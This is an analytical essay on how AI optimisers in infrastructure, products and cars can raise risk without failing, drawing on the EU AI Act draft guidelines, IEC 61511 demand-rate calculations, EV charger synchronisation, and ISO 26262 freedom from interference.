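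The larger difference is that the Commission drops dangerous failure as an alternative test for infrastructure. An AI system in infrastructure is a safety component only if it performs one of six listed safety functions, such as detecting dangerous situations or limiting harm, and directly protects the infrastructure. This is hard to reconcile with the Act. Article 3(14) contains a single definition for both products and infrastructure, and the Commission itself explains the infrastructure category on the grounds that a failure could endanger people on a large scale. Since July, Article 6(1b) has also made dangerous failure sufficient, and the legislators did not limit that rule to products.

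Among other systems, the Commission excludes one that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid, for example every 15 minutes, citing a "lack of a direct link between the system and potential harm". It does so even though it accepts that a malfunction could mislead the people who plan the grid's operation and the companies that trade on it, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply.

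The result may well be right, because a bad forecast does not cause a blackout by itself. A human supervises the forecaster, and grid operators keep reserves for unexpected imbalances. But these safeguards depend on the grid and can change. If an operator cut its reserves because forecasts had become more accurate, a forecasting error would be more dangerous even though the software was the same. Neither Article 3(14) nor Article 6(1b) requires the link between failure and harm to be direct. A provider applying them would have to examine what happens after a bad forecast, while the Commission's test lets it end the analysis sooner.

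Some of the other grid examples are hard to tell apart. The Commission's draft classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies and warns the control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads. The Commission reasons that the second system is only one precaution among several and just gives operators more options, but the first system also only supports decisions. Elsewhere in the draft, the Commission says that human involvement makes no difference to whether a system falls within a listed use. The *Critical Infrastructure* page of the Commission's help site, the AI Act Service Desk, also classifies the two systems differently without explaining the difference.

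The Commission also argues that the warning system does not cause an outage by wrongly predicting one. This argument covers false alarms but not missed outages, even though the Commission counts both false positives and false negatives as possible failures in the products part of the draft.

For road traffic, the Commission does rely on the effects of failure. It includes a control system whose main advantage is better flow on busy roads, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances or make collisions at junctions more likely. It excludes a traffic analysis platform that only provides insights and does not trigger changes that could affect safety. A provider can apply this distinction between controlling equipment and giving advice, but the Commission does not follow it consistently, since it also includes a real-time translation tool that helps control centres talk to drivers.

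The draft's treatment of predictive maintenance is the least consistent. Both parts of the draft treat detecting the need for maintenance as a safety function if neglect could lead to physical harm, and the Commission's example is an AI system that detects worn parts. Yet the Commission excludes a predictive maintenance tool for road infrastructure because the tool "merely helps prevent failures" and the infrastructure can function without it. It excludes another for gas pipelines because the existing safety systems work independently. But it includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, which it compares to an emergency button, even though it describes that system as unnecessary for managing the bridge.

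Backup protection may explain some of these differences. The Commission advises providers to consider whether a redundant system could prevent the harm, and a pipeline operator that inspects the whole line every year has some protection against a missed warning. Suppose the AI tool performs well for five years and the operator then inspects only every third year to save money. The tool has become the main way to find corrosion between inspections. Its safety function would now be hard to deny, even though its code and the provider's description of it have not changed. IEC 61508 requires designers who rely on a control system's good record in this way to support it with evidence. Under the draft guidelines, the provider classifies the tool before sale and may never hear about the new inspection schedule.

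### Optimisers that raise risk without failing

Neither alternative in Article 3(14) clearly covers an optimiser that makes equipment more dangerous while working as intended. The Commission's reference to drift helps with some cases, such as a boiler tuner whose estimates of the air supply become less accurate over two winters, which is a malfunction. But a tuner that learns to run the boiler on less air and saves more gas each winter is working as intended.

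The best defence of the current test is that providers can apply it when they need to, which is before they put an AI system on the market. At that point a provider knows the system's purpose and can study possible failures with established methods, but it cannot know how often the flue device will have to act in each of 100,000 homes, because that depends on chimneys, maintenance and weather. If classification depended on this frequency, a provider might discover only years later that its product had been high-risk. Almost any optimiser changes some risk slightly, so a test that covered every increase in risk would make nearly all of them high-risk. Even if a tuner is excluded from the definition, the boiler must still comply with the safety legislation for gas appliances.

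This is a good argument against classifying systems by what happens after sale. It is weaker against a test based on the settings an optimiser can reach. Before sale, a provider can fix the lowest air supply the tuner may choose and check that the boiler remains safe at that limit. Machine builders already do this kind of check for systems that learn within specified bounds. The legislators could have required it by extending Article 6(1b) from failure to any operation the system's design permits. Providers would have more analysis to do, but they could finish it before sale, and a tuner with well-chosen limits would still be outside the definition.

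The Act also does little to reveal mistakes in the original classification. Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale. A provider that has classified its optimiser as harmless has no such duty under the Act, so it may never collect the data that would show that the classification was wrong.

### What classification triggers, and when

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, allow for human oversight, protect the system from cyberattacks and have a quality management system. For AI in products, these duties apply only if the product's own legislation requires a third-party assessment. Under Article 6(1c), assessments required solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer count. The European Commission accepts that a smart thermostat can be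 a safety component if its failure endangers people, but the EU's rules for radio equipment allow manufacturers to assess the safety of such devices themselves. A thermostat covered only by those rules could therefore be a safety component without being high-risk.

Where the requirements come from also depends on the product. The Act's first annex lists product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as lifts and gas appliances. For products in Section B, such as cars, lawmakers are to write corresponding requirements into the sector's own legislation. The European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026 to avoid overlapping rules.

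| AI safety component in | Where the requirements come from | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure | The AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Lifts, gas appliances and other Section A products | The AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | New rules under the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Vehicle legislation | No single date |

The definition of a safety component is the same for machinery as for gas appliances, but for machinery the Commission must turn the AI Act's requirements into detailed rules in the Machinery Regulation. Those rules must keep the level of protection consistent with the Act. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing laws for Section A products provide equivalent protection, so that parts of the Act need not apply. Until it has done both, manufacturers cannot know exactly which obligations classification will bring.

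The legislators delayed the high-risk rules partly because the supporting technical standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The shortage affects manufacturers whose product laws let them skip an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If their product contains a high-risk AI system, they may skip it only if standards or equivalent specifications also cover all the Act's technical requirements for that system.

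A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A boiler model first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on the market for years with a combustion tuner that never had to meet the requirements. Learning alone would probably not end the exemption, because a tuner that learns in people's homes changes its behaviour but not its design in the ordinary sense.

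### Products with several functions in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with a related problem in medical products that combine functions it regulates as medical devices with functions it does not. Its non-binding guidance, *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), sets out its policy. The FDA does not regulate the other functions in their own right but can consider their impact on the device functions, as Criterion Edge's *FDA Provides Guidance on the Regulation of Multiple Function Products* explains. *FDA Finalizes Guidance Multiple Function Devices*, an article in the trade magazine 24x7, describes the agency's concern as the safety and effectiveness of the function under review. Commenters on the 2018 draft included the medical technology association AdvaMed and the manufacturers BD and GE Healthcare, and the FDA added clarifications and examples in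 response to comments.

The FDA can examine a function's effect on safety without first reclassifying the function. Suppose a phone app sounds an alarm when a person with diabetes has dangerously low blood sugar, and also includes an exercise planner. On its own, the planner is a fitness function, and a fault in it would usually just produce a poor training plan. An FDA reviewer assessing the alarm could still ask whether the planner might drain the phone's battery, delay the alarm or cover it with messages. If so, the maker would have to deal with the problem, but the planner would remain unregulated.

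The FDA also encourages designers to separate functions where possible. The agency thinks separation can improve risk control, particularly for cybersecurity, according to *FDA issues final guidance on multiple function devices*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA may ask for design validation documents during its review. Makers can ask it to consider any positive effect another function has on the device.

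An EU regulator could borrow this approach by requiring boiler makers to assess how every optimiser, whether or not it is a safety component, affects the flue device and the overheating limiter. The approach works best where an important protective function is already under review. It would help less with the combustion tuner, which can produce carbon monoxide without affecting any other function.

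It could also miss some increases in risk during normal operation. If the exercise planner works well and its user trains harder, their blood sugar may fall too low more often. The alarm is as reliable as before, so a review limited to its performance might find no adverse effect. But the user now depends on the alarm more often, and each low it misses could be dangerous.

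## Calculating how an optimiser can raise risk without failing

An optimiser can add risk by making a protective system act more often, as the exercise planner did with the blood sugar alarm. To estimate how much, engineers can calculate the approximate frequency of hazardous events by multiplying the demand rate (how often the protective system is called on to act) by the system's probability of failure on demand (PFD).

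Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank reaches the trip point, where a shutdown function has to act, once every ten years. If the function's probability of failure on demand is 0.01, the tank will exceed its safe pressure about once in 1,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year). The owner then installs an optimiser that increases output by running the tank closer to its limit, and the pressure reaches the trip point every two years. The tank will now exceed its safe pressure about once in 200 years (0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 a year). This is five times as often as before, even though the optimiser meets its specification and the shutdown function has not changed.

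### Making up for extra demands

The owner can restore the original risk by reducing the PFD to 0.002, for example by testing the shutdown function more often. A hidden failure between two tests lasts for half the interval on average, so the PFD of a simple function is about half its failure rate multiplied by the time between tests.

Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *How to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs) classified as high-demand mode*, applied this to a drum that collects gas on its way to a flare. When the pressure gets too high, the shutdown function must open a valve. If it does not, a mechanical device opens at a slightly higher pressure. They kept the tolerable risk constant and increased the number of demands.

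| Demands per year | Required PFD | Required SIL | Tests per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 | SIL 2 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.002 | SIL 2 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.001 | SIL 2 | 18 |
| 20 | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | 36 |

The equipment is the same in every row. If an optimiser increased demands from two a year to five, the function would still need SIL 2, but technicians would have to test it every 41 days instead of every 102. A plant that kept to its old test schedule would exceed its risk limit, and nobody could tell from the SIL. Lundteigen and colleagues say that very frequent testing is unrealistic and wears out the equipment. They suggest counting successful responses to real demands as tests.

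### Above one demand a year

The formula becomes less accurate as demands become more frequent. It assumes that a hidden failure usually lasts until the next test, but when demands are frequent, one will often reveal the failure first by causing a hazardous event. If technicians then repair the function, each failure causes at most one hazardous event, so these events cannot outnumber the failures, however many demands there are.

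The flare drum's shutdown function has about 4.1 hidden dangerous failures per million hours, or 0.036 a year. The table below assumes that technicians test the function once a year, that demands arrive at random and that repairs are immediate.

| Demands per year | Hazardous events per year by the simple formula | Hazardous events per year if demands also reveal failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0018 | 0.0017 |
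| 0.5 | 0.0090 | 0.0077 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.034 |

At 20 demands a year, the simple formula gives a result ten times too high. *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* (Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues, 2015) likewise found that the standard PFD formulas become very conservative as demands increase. Extra demands therefore matter most where demands used to be rare. Going from 0.1 to 0.5 a year makes hazardous events more than four times as frequent, while going from 5 to 20 increases their frequency by less than a fifth.

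A small increase in risk can trigger a large change in what the rules require. Under IEC 61511, a function that needs SIL 2 must keep working after any single hardware fault if it is in high-demand mode (more than one demand a year), but not if it is in low-demand mode. An optimiser that increased demands from 0.9 to 1.1 a year could therefore require the owner to install a second sensor and a second valve.

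In high-demand mode, engineers may also state the reliability target as either a PFD or dangerous failures per hour, and the standard does not specify which to use. For the flare drum at 20 demands a year, the same tolerable risk requires SIL 3 if they use the PFD and SIL 1 if they use failures per hour. *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* (Hokstad, 2014) calls the distinction between low-demand and high-demand modes somewhat arbitrary.

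### Running closer to the limit

The number of extra demands an optimiser causes depends on how much margin it uses up. Suppose the pressure in the tank is normally distributed, with an average of 80 bar and a standard deviation of 5 bar, and the trip point is 100 bar. The trip point is then four standard deviations above the average, and the pressure exceeds it 0.003% of the time. If an optimiser raises the average to 85 bar, the margin shrinks to three standard deviations and the pressure exceeds the trip point 0.13% of the time, about 43 times as much.

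The number of separate demands rises slightly less, by a factor of 33, because each excursion above the limit also lasts longer. If the pressure drifts up and down about once a day, a 5-bar change in the average would take the shutdown function from one demand every eight years to four a year, which would move it from low-demand to high-demand mode.

A learning optimiser could make the same change in ten steps of half a bar. Each step would increase the time above the limit by 40% to 52%. An engineer who compared each week's settings with the previous week's might see nothing worth investigating, so engineers should compare them with the settings in the original hazard analysis.

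The factor of 43 depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, which often underestimates extreme values in real plants. With a heavier-tailed Laplace distribution, the same change would make exceedances only about four times as likely, but before the change they would already have been 55 times as likely as in the normal case. Engineers need data on the plant's actual extremes before they rely on either figure.

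Optimisation can also leave the risk unchanged. If a better controller halves the standard deviation to 2.5 bar, the owner can raise the average to 90 bar and the limit will still be four standard deviations away. The plant produces more, with the same probability of exceeding the limit. This holds for any distribution that keeps its shape. If the owner raises the average only to 85 bar, the margin grows to six standard deviations and the optimiser makes the plant safer. So whether an optimiser increases risk depends largely on how much of the improvement in control the owner uses to raise output.

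But the new arrangement relies on the better controller. If operators switch it off for maintenance and leave the average at 90 bar, the standard deviation returns to 5 bar and the limit is only two standard deviations away. The pressure would then exceed the limit 2.3% of the time, about 700 times as often as originally. The controller was installed to increase output, but the plant now needs it to stay within its limits. The owner can avoid this by making the set-point return to 80 bar whenever the controller is off.

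Halving the distance in bar also leaves less room for disturbances that the controller cannot reduce. If a blocked outlet makes the pressure rise by 1 bar per second, the pressure now reaches the trip point in 10 seconds instead of 20.

### One sensor for two jobs

The simple formula holds only if the cause of the demand does not also disable the protection, and a fault in a shared sensor can do both. Suppose the optimiser and the shutdown function use the same pressure sensor, which starts to read too low. The optimiser raises the pressure because it appears to be well below the limit, and the shutdown function does not act because it receives the same wrong reading.

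In the flare drum study, Lundteigen and colleagues assumed a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour for the sensor. They call their data hypothetical but close to handbook values. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this rate gives about 0.0088 failures, or one every 114 years. If each failure leads to excessive pressure, the shared sensor alone causes almost nine times as many hazardous events as the 0.001 a year calculated for the tank assuming independence.

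This result depends on several assumptions:

- Every dangerous sensor failure makes the reading too low, and by enough to matter.
- The optimiser pushes the real pressure past the limit before anyone notices.
- No diagnostic check or second sensor reveals the error.
- No other protection, such as a mechanical relief valve, prevents the harm.

The first assumption is the most pessimistic, because some sensors freeze at a normal reading or fail in a way operators quickly notice. But even if only one sensor failure in nine led to excessive pressure, the shared sensor would contribute about as much risk as everything else in the calculation.

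More frequent testing would help little, because the failure of a shared sensor creates its own demand, perhaps within hours. When the sensors are separate, a hidden failure in the shutdown function is harmless until a demand arrives, so technicians usually have time to find it. Separate sensors are a better solution, although a common cause, such as a blockage or calibration mistake, may still affect both. If 5% of sensor failures affected both, the shared contribution would fall to 0.00044 a year, less than half of the original 0.001.

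This problem can arise without AI or optimisation, because an ordinary controller that holds the pressure at a fixed set-point will also raise it if the sensor reads too low. The optimiser makes the problem worse by allowing a smaller sensor error to cause harm. At an average of 80 bar, the sensor typically has to read 20 bar too low before the tank reaches its limit, while at 90 bar an error of 10 bar is enough.

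### A million chargers and one price signal

An optimiser may also be harmless alone but dangerous when many copies respond to the same signal. Home chargers for electric cars typically draw about 7 kilowatts and can wait for cheap electricity. If a million of them start when the price drops at midnight, consumption rises by 7 gigawatts at once.

An electricity system has to keep supply and consumption in balance, and a sudden shortfall in supply makes the frequency of the alternating current drop below its normal 50 hertz (Hz). In Britain, an automatic scheme starts to disconnect customers at 48.8 Hz to prevent a complete collapse. The security standard requires cover for a sudden loss of supply of up to 1,800 megawatts, according to *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), an independent review for the energy regulator, Ofgem. A sudden increase in consumption has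 the same effect on the balance as a loss of supply, so 257,000 chargers starting together would match that figure, and a million would be almost four times as much.

For a million chargers to start together on a given night, roughly 2.3 to 3.5 million would have to follow the same price, because the typical owner in Rowland, *The emerging EV overnight demand peak*, charges at home two or three times a week. Sygensys' *Resilient Electrical Vehicle Charging* (2022) gives a similar calculation for 2035, when the scenarios it uses have 12 to 26 million electric vehicles in Britain. If 2% of their chargers switched on together, consumption would jump by 1.7 to 3.6 gigawatts. Sygensys prepared the report for the system operator but also develops products for managing electricity demand, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Bell confirms that sudden changes in demand from smart devices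 already show up in frequency records, but says they are not yet large enough to require much additional reserve.

Britain has responded with *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), which require a charger to wait for a random time of up to 10 minutes whenever it would start charging or change its rate. Chargers must also be capable of a 30-minute delay, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable. The owner or user can override the delay. It also does not apply if something else has already imposed an equivalent delay, or if the charger is providing a grid-balancing service, for which it may have to react immediately.

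With random delays of up to 10 minutes, a million chargers would add about 12 megawatts per second instead of 7 gigawatts at once. The increase would take two and a half minutes to reach 1,800 megawatts, which gives other generators and batteries time to respond. The delay would still help if many owners overrode it, since about a quarter of them would have to cancel it before their chargers alone added 1,800 megawatts in one step. But after ten minutes the chargers would still be drawing the full 7 gigawatts. Sygensys warns of rapid increases of several gigawatts even with random delays. In Energy Innovation Basecamp's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?*, network companies ask for another solution as charging grows.

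A short delay does even less for the cables and transformers that serve a neighbourhood. In *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025) collected charging data from 96 homes whose chargers followed cheap night-time tariffs, and used it to simulate networks of 120 and 205 homes. When more than about 30% of the homes had electric cars, a new peak at around 1 a.m. exceeded the usual evening peak. At higher shares, it was up to four times as high as the evening peak in three of the four networks, and 2.4 times in the other. The cars' distance from the transformer made little difference, because the problem was the timing. Since the cars charge for hours, spreading their starts over ten minutes would barely lower the peak.

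Every charger in the trial was doing what its owner wanted, yet the load and voltage that Samende and colleagues measured show how overloads could still arise. The researchers did not measure injuries or power cuts, so their results don't show how much harm the overloads would do.

The same could happen with the household heating schedulers that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat as harmless. If 600,000 heat pumps drawing 3 kilowatts each started together, they would add 1,800 megawatts of demand. The Commission's conclusion is reasonable for one home but does not cover a whole fleet.

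### Leveson's argument about whole systems

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a general explanation for cases like these in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She argues that safety is a property of a whole system and that engineers cannot establish it by checking the parts one at a time. For example, whether a reliable valve is safe to open depends on what the rest of the plant is doing. Reliability differs from safety because a component can work exactly as specified and still cause an accident, or fail without hurting anyone.

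Leveson gives the example of a chemical reactor in England where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all its settings as they were. One day it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, and it did as specified. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve.

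The accident happened because a rule that was sensible in most situations was wrong at that moment. The computer did not malfunction, and low oil in a gearbox was not dangerous in itself. Leveson concludes that designers should treat safety as a problem of control, by deciding which states the system must never enter and then checking that its controllers, including people and organisations, keep it out of them.

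The tank and charger examples support Leveson's argument because the optimiser can cause more demands, and the chargers can strain the grid, without anything breaking. The shared sensor example supports it less because that accident starts with an ordinary component failure that a conventional analysis should find.

Conventional safety engineers also accept part of the argument. Lundteigen advises analysts not to divide equipment into very small pieces, because they may miss important interactions. For example, an analyst who studies a ship's propeller without its engine will not understand the risks. Leveson goes further and argues that an analyst cannot judge the safety of a function without its context.

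The obvious objection is that this makes every function safety-relevant. A car radio can distract the driver, and office lighting can leave someone in the dark on the stairs. If everything is safety-relevant, the term no longer helps engineers decide which functions justify the cost of safety-grade development.

Leveson's own method of hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, partly addresses this because analysts can assess each command without having to label the whole function. They start by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For each command a controller can give, they ask whether a listed hazard could result from giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time, or continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon. If so, they write a constraint, such as "do not add catalyst unless cooling water is flowing". Otherwise, they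 need not consider the command further.

This excludes some optimisers, but possibly too few. Almost any optimiser that acts on dangerous equipment will have some route to a hazard, and the method does not rank routes by likelihood. Leveson is sceptical of putting probabilities on software errors and management decisions, for which there are often no meaningful failure rates. Engineers therefore have no simple way to tell a remote possibility from a serious one.

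### Whether a risk threshold solves the problem

Another reply to the objection is that influence comes in degrees. Engineers could calculate how much an optimiser changes the frequency of a hazardous event, and treat the optimiser as safety-relevant only if the change exceeds a threshold. Similar thresholds already exist for total risk. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of a main safety function, such as an escape route, no more than once in 10,000 years. The limit for an individual event that could cause such a loss is typically ten times stricter.

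If the tank also has a mechanical relief valve that fails one time in 100 and does not use the sensor, each of the earlier results falls by a factor of 100. The table is based on the simplifying assumption that the original 0.001 a year came entirely from parts of the shutdown function other than the sensor.

| Change to the tank | Hazardous events per year | Within 1 in 10,000 years? | Within 1 in 100,000 years? |
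|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | Yes | Just |
| Demands rise from 0.1 to 0.5 a year | 0.00005 | Yes | No |
| Optimiser and shutdown function share a sensor | 0.000098 | Just | No |
| Both changes | 0.00014 | No | No |

The threshold gives a clear answer in each case, and that answer depends heavily on the relief valve. But under the less strict limit, each change is acceptable alone and the two together are not. Two teams that each checked only their own change against the limit would both get approval. The threshold therefore has to apply to the equipment's total risk, and someone has to track how much of the allowance each change uses.

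Chargers show the same problem on a larger scale. Each charger adds 7 kilowatts, far below any sensible threshold for a national grid. The relevant load is the total from all the devices that respond to the same signal, but no single manufacturer controls them all. The random delay avoids this problem because it applies to every charger, however small its own load.

The reply also depends on engineers being able to measure the influence. Counting demands is a slow way to do this. If an optimiser increases demands from one every ten years to one every two years, there is still a 37% chance that none will occur in the first two years. Measuring the margin is much quicker, because engineers can estimate the average pressure and its standard deviation from a few weeks of ordinary operating data. An owner who monitors the margin can detect most of the change before the first extra demand occurs,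 though these data are less informative about rare extremes.

Events with a common cause are harder to measure. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, publishes an unusually explicit comparison of risk and cost. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026) dates the requirement for this comparison to a power cut in August 2019 that affected more than a million customers. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) proposed keeping less energy stored in spinning machines, which slow changes in frequency. This would save £96 million a year. With some additional fast reserve, NESO expected the frequency to fall to 49.2 Hz once in 23 years and to 48.8 Hz once in 30 years.

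The previous year's estimate for 49.2 Hz had been once in 29 years. According to NESO, the estimate changed mainly because it had reconsidered how likely several losses were to happen together. Bell explains why such estimates are uncertain. If two losses are independent, you can multiply their probabilities, but if one triggers the other or both have the same cause, the combined event is more likely. NESO had based its figures for simultaneous losses on six years of data. Bell agreed with its general approach and thought the saving was possible without undue risk, but could not verify the figure of once in 23 years from what NESO had published.

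NESO's assessment also did not address the risk of smart loads switching together, and Bell recommended a separate investigation. Past data are a poor guide to this risk because the number of chargers is growing and a new tariff can suddenly synchronise them. Engineers can calculate the largest step in demand that a tariff could cause without knowing how often it would happen, and can limit it, as Britain has done with the random delay.

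## Interference between programs that share hardware or data

Smart chargers affect one another through the grid, but programs can affect each other more directly when they share a processor, memory or messages. A car maker that runs an optimising function and a safety function on the same chip therefore has to show that the optimising function cannot stop the safety function from working. Engineers have well-tested ways to do this for conventional software. AI makes it harder because a large model reads so much data that it can slow down the programs beside it even when it is working correctly.

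### Freedom from interference and independence

ISO 26262 defines freedom from interference as the "absence of cascading failures between two or more elements" that could violate a safety requirement. The standard's vocabulary, *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2018), describes a cascading failure as one element's failure causing another to fail. For example, a voice assistant might crash and disable the collision warning. The definition allows harmless cascades, as the consultancy exida points out. If the crash only erased the radio presets, it would not violate a safety requirement.

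Independence is a stronger condition than freedom from interference. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* describes it as the absence of any dependent failure that could violate a safety requirement, which rules out common cause failures as well as cascading ones. ISO gives the example of a system that compares two temperature sensors and goes into a safe state if they differ by 5°C or more. If one cause makes both sensors read 20°C too low, their readings still match and the system does not detect the error. Neither sensor made the other fail, so they are free from interference, but they are not independent because their failures share a cause. Engineers need independence whenever they multiply the failure probabilities of two protections to estimate the chance that both fail.

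Both definitions rely on the word "failure", which the 2011 edition describes as an element losing its ability to perform a function. A program that floods another with messages while still doing its own job has arguably not failed. In *A question about ISO26262*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Haworth (2017) doubted that the definition's wording quite matched what its writers meant. Drew replied that anyone who refused to fix such a program on these grounds had bigger problems than the wording of the standard. Most engineers would probably agree, but the 2018 definition still requires the first element to fail, and an AI optimiser that slows another program while working as designed does not clearly meet that requirement.

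### Three routes for interference

The standard's examples of interference are broader than its definition. They fall under timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information. AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership of car makers and suppliers that publishes a common software architecture for vehicle controllers, lists them and describes safeguards against them.

If an infotainment program locks a shared device and does not release it, a warning program waiting for the device can miss its deadline. AUTOSAR's operating system can limit how long each task runs, how long it holds a lock and how often it starts. It uses these limits instead of checking deadlines because the task that misses a deadline may not be the one that caused the delay. A separate watchdog can measure the time between two marked points in a program, but it calculates this time only when the program reaches the second point,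 so this check does not detect a program that never gets there.

Memory failures can be more unpredictable. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the US aviation regulator, attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function. Cars usually guard against this with a memory protection unit, hardware that stops a program from writing outside its own area. AUTOSAR warns that on some chips this unit controls only its own processor core, so other cores, and devices that access memory directly, can bypass it. Engineers who put an AI model on a graphics processor therefore need to check that the protection covers that processor too.

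Exchange of information can fail if a busy channel delivers a speed reading late or to the wrong program. The sender can add a counter, a checksum and an identifier to each message to help the receiver detect missing, repeated, altered or misdirected messages. A timeout detects when messages stop arriving. In one AUTOSAR format the checksum has only 8 bits, so if engineers chose the identifiers at random, about one pair of identifiers in 256 would produce the same checksum. A message sent to the wrong program could then pass the check.

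How late a message can arrive and still be usable depends on what it describes. Rushby gives the example of an engine oil temperature that changes by at most 1% of its range per second. If the receiver needs the temperature to within 0.5%, the sender can mark each reading as valid for half a second.

### Analysing an assistant and a collision warning

Suppose a car's central computer runs a voice assistant, classified as QM, and a collision warning program that must meet ASIL B. The assistant uses a language model on the chip's graphics processor, while the warning program runs on the ordinary processor cores. The warning program receives a camera image every 100 milliseconds, normally takes 60 milliseconds to process it, and has to finish before the next one arrives.

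ISO 26262 requires a dependent-failure analysis for such a combination. The chipmaker Analog Devices describes this as checking every part of the design for ways that something in the QM channel could make a connected part of the ASIL channel fail. The analysis takes a lot of work. Engineers start by listing everything the two functions share. For each item, they work out how a fault could spread, choose a barrier and decide how to test it.

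| Shared resource | How the warning could fail | Barrier | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | The assistant gets stuck in a loop and uses all the time | Reserved cores or enforced time limits | Put an endless loop in the assistant |
| Memory contents | The assistant overwrites the warning program's data | Memory protection that includes the graphics processor | Try to write to that data from every processor |
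| Memory bandwidth and caches | The language model's reads delay the warning program | Separate memory or a limit on the model's reads | Run long requests and a program that reads memory constantly |
| Vehicle-speed messages | The assistant floods the channel and readings arrive late | Sending limits, counters and timeouts | Delay, repeat and delete messages |
| Loudspeaker | The assistant is talking when a warning is due | Priority for warnings or a separate buzzer | Trigger a warning during a long answer |
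| Power supply | A voltage drop stops both functions | Separate supplies or an external monitor | Lower the voltage |

A voltage drop that stops both functions is a common cause failure, so it does not affect freedom from interference. It would matter if the designers relied on the assistant to announce that the collision warning had stopped working, because the two functions would then need to be independent.

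When the driver asks a long question, the language model reads its parameters from memory over and over, using bandwidth that the warning program needs for its own data. The warning program then takes 120 milliseconds instead of 60 to finish one image and misses the deadline. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car travels another 3 metres for each lost image. Because a long question is normal use and not a fault that engineers can inject, the tests must include ordinary heavy workloads as well as broken software.

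The engineers can compare the warning program's timing when the assistant is switched off, working normally and misbehaving. If 3,000 representative tests produce no late image, the engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 images is late. At ten images a second, however, one in 1,000 would still mean 36 late images an hour. Tests alone can't show that interference is rare enough, so the engineers also need an argument based on the design of the barriers.

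### When the programs cannot be separated

ISO 26262 has a rule like the one in IEC 61508 for functions with different SILs. If the engineers cannot show freedom from interference, all the software on the chip must meet the highest ASIL present. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, calls this a "Maximum ASIL Design", as opposed to a "Mixed ASIL Design". The voice assistant would then have to meet ASIL B, even though nobody relies on it for safety. This is hardly realistic for a large language model, because reviewers cannot read its logic as they would read ordinary code. The car maker would more likely buy a second chip, use a much simpler assistant, or suspend the assistant whenever the car is moving.

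The same assistant might therefore be QM in an expensive car with two chips and need ASIL B in a cheaper car with one. But engineers are less likely to miss this reclassification than one caused by a change in how drivers behave, because the standard requires them to look for it.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the specification for AI in cars. It applies wherever engineers can foreseeably give an AI system safety requirements. One of its examples is an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. It covers usage levels A1, A2 and C, so it would apply to an assistant that can delay the collision warning through shared memory, but not to one separated enough to reach level D.

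Requiring the highest grade for everything can also make a product less safe. Rushby observes that without partitions inside an autopilot, all its software is likely to need Level A, the strictest grade in the aviation guidelines of the time. This discourages designers from adding useful extras such as continuous self-tests or messages to the pilot. Partitioning lets them add these at a lower grade, but the partitioning mechanism has to meet at least the grade of the most critical function it protects.

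### Partitioning in aircraft computers

Aircraft designers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot or flight management, its own computer. A fault in one was unlikely to reach another because they shared little. But a large airliner could need as many as 50 processors for its major functions, which added weight, power use and maintenance. In the 1990s designers began to move several functions onto shared computers, an approach called integrated modular avionics. Rushby's report examines how to keep faults as well contained on a shared computer as on separate ones.

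Rushby proposes a "Gold Standard" under which faults should spread no further than they would if each partition had its own processor and dedicated communication lines. An alternative requires that software in one partition not affect the behaviour or performance of software in another. Its practical advantage is that developers can test and certify a function with the other partitions empty, and it will run the same way once they are full. The alternative needs an exception for functions that are supposed to exchange data.

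Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another's programs or data, or commanding its devices. Temporal partitioning prevents software in one partition from affecting the service that another gets from shared resources, including their speed. In the simplest scheme, a small core of the operating system runs the partitions on a fixed timetable, for example giving one of them 20 milliseconds in every 100. Rushby finds that fixed time slots are not enough, because a device working for one partition can slow access to memory while another is running. He calls for "draconian measures" that forbid any device to interrupt the processor or use memory except on behalf of the partition whose turn it is.

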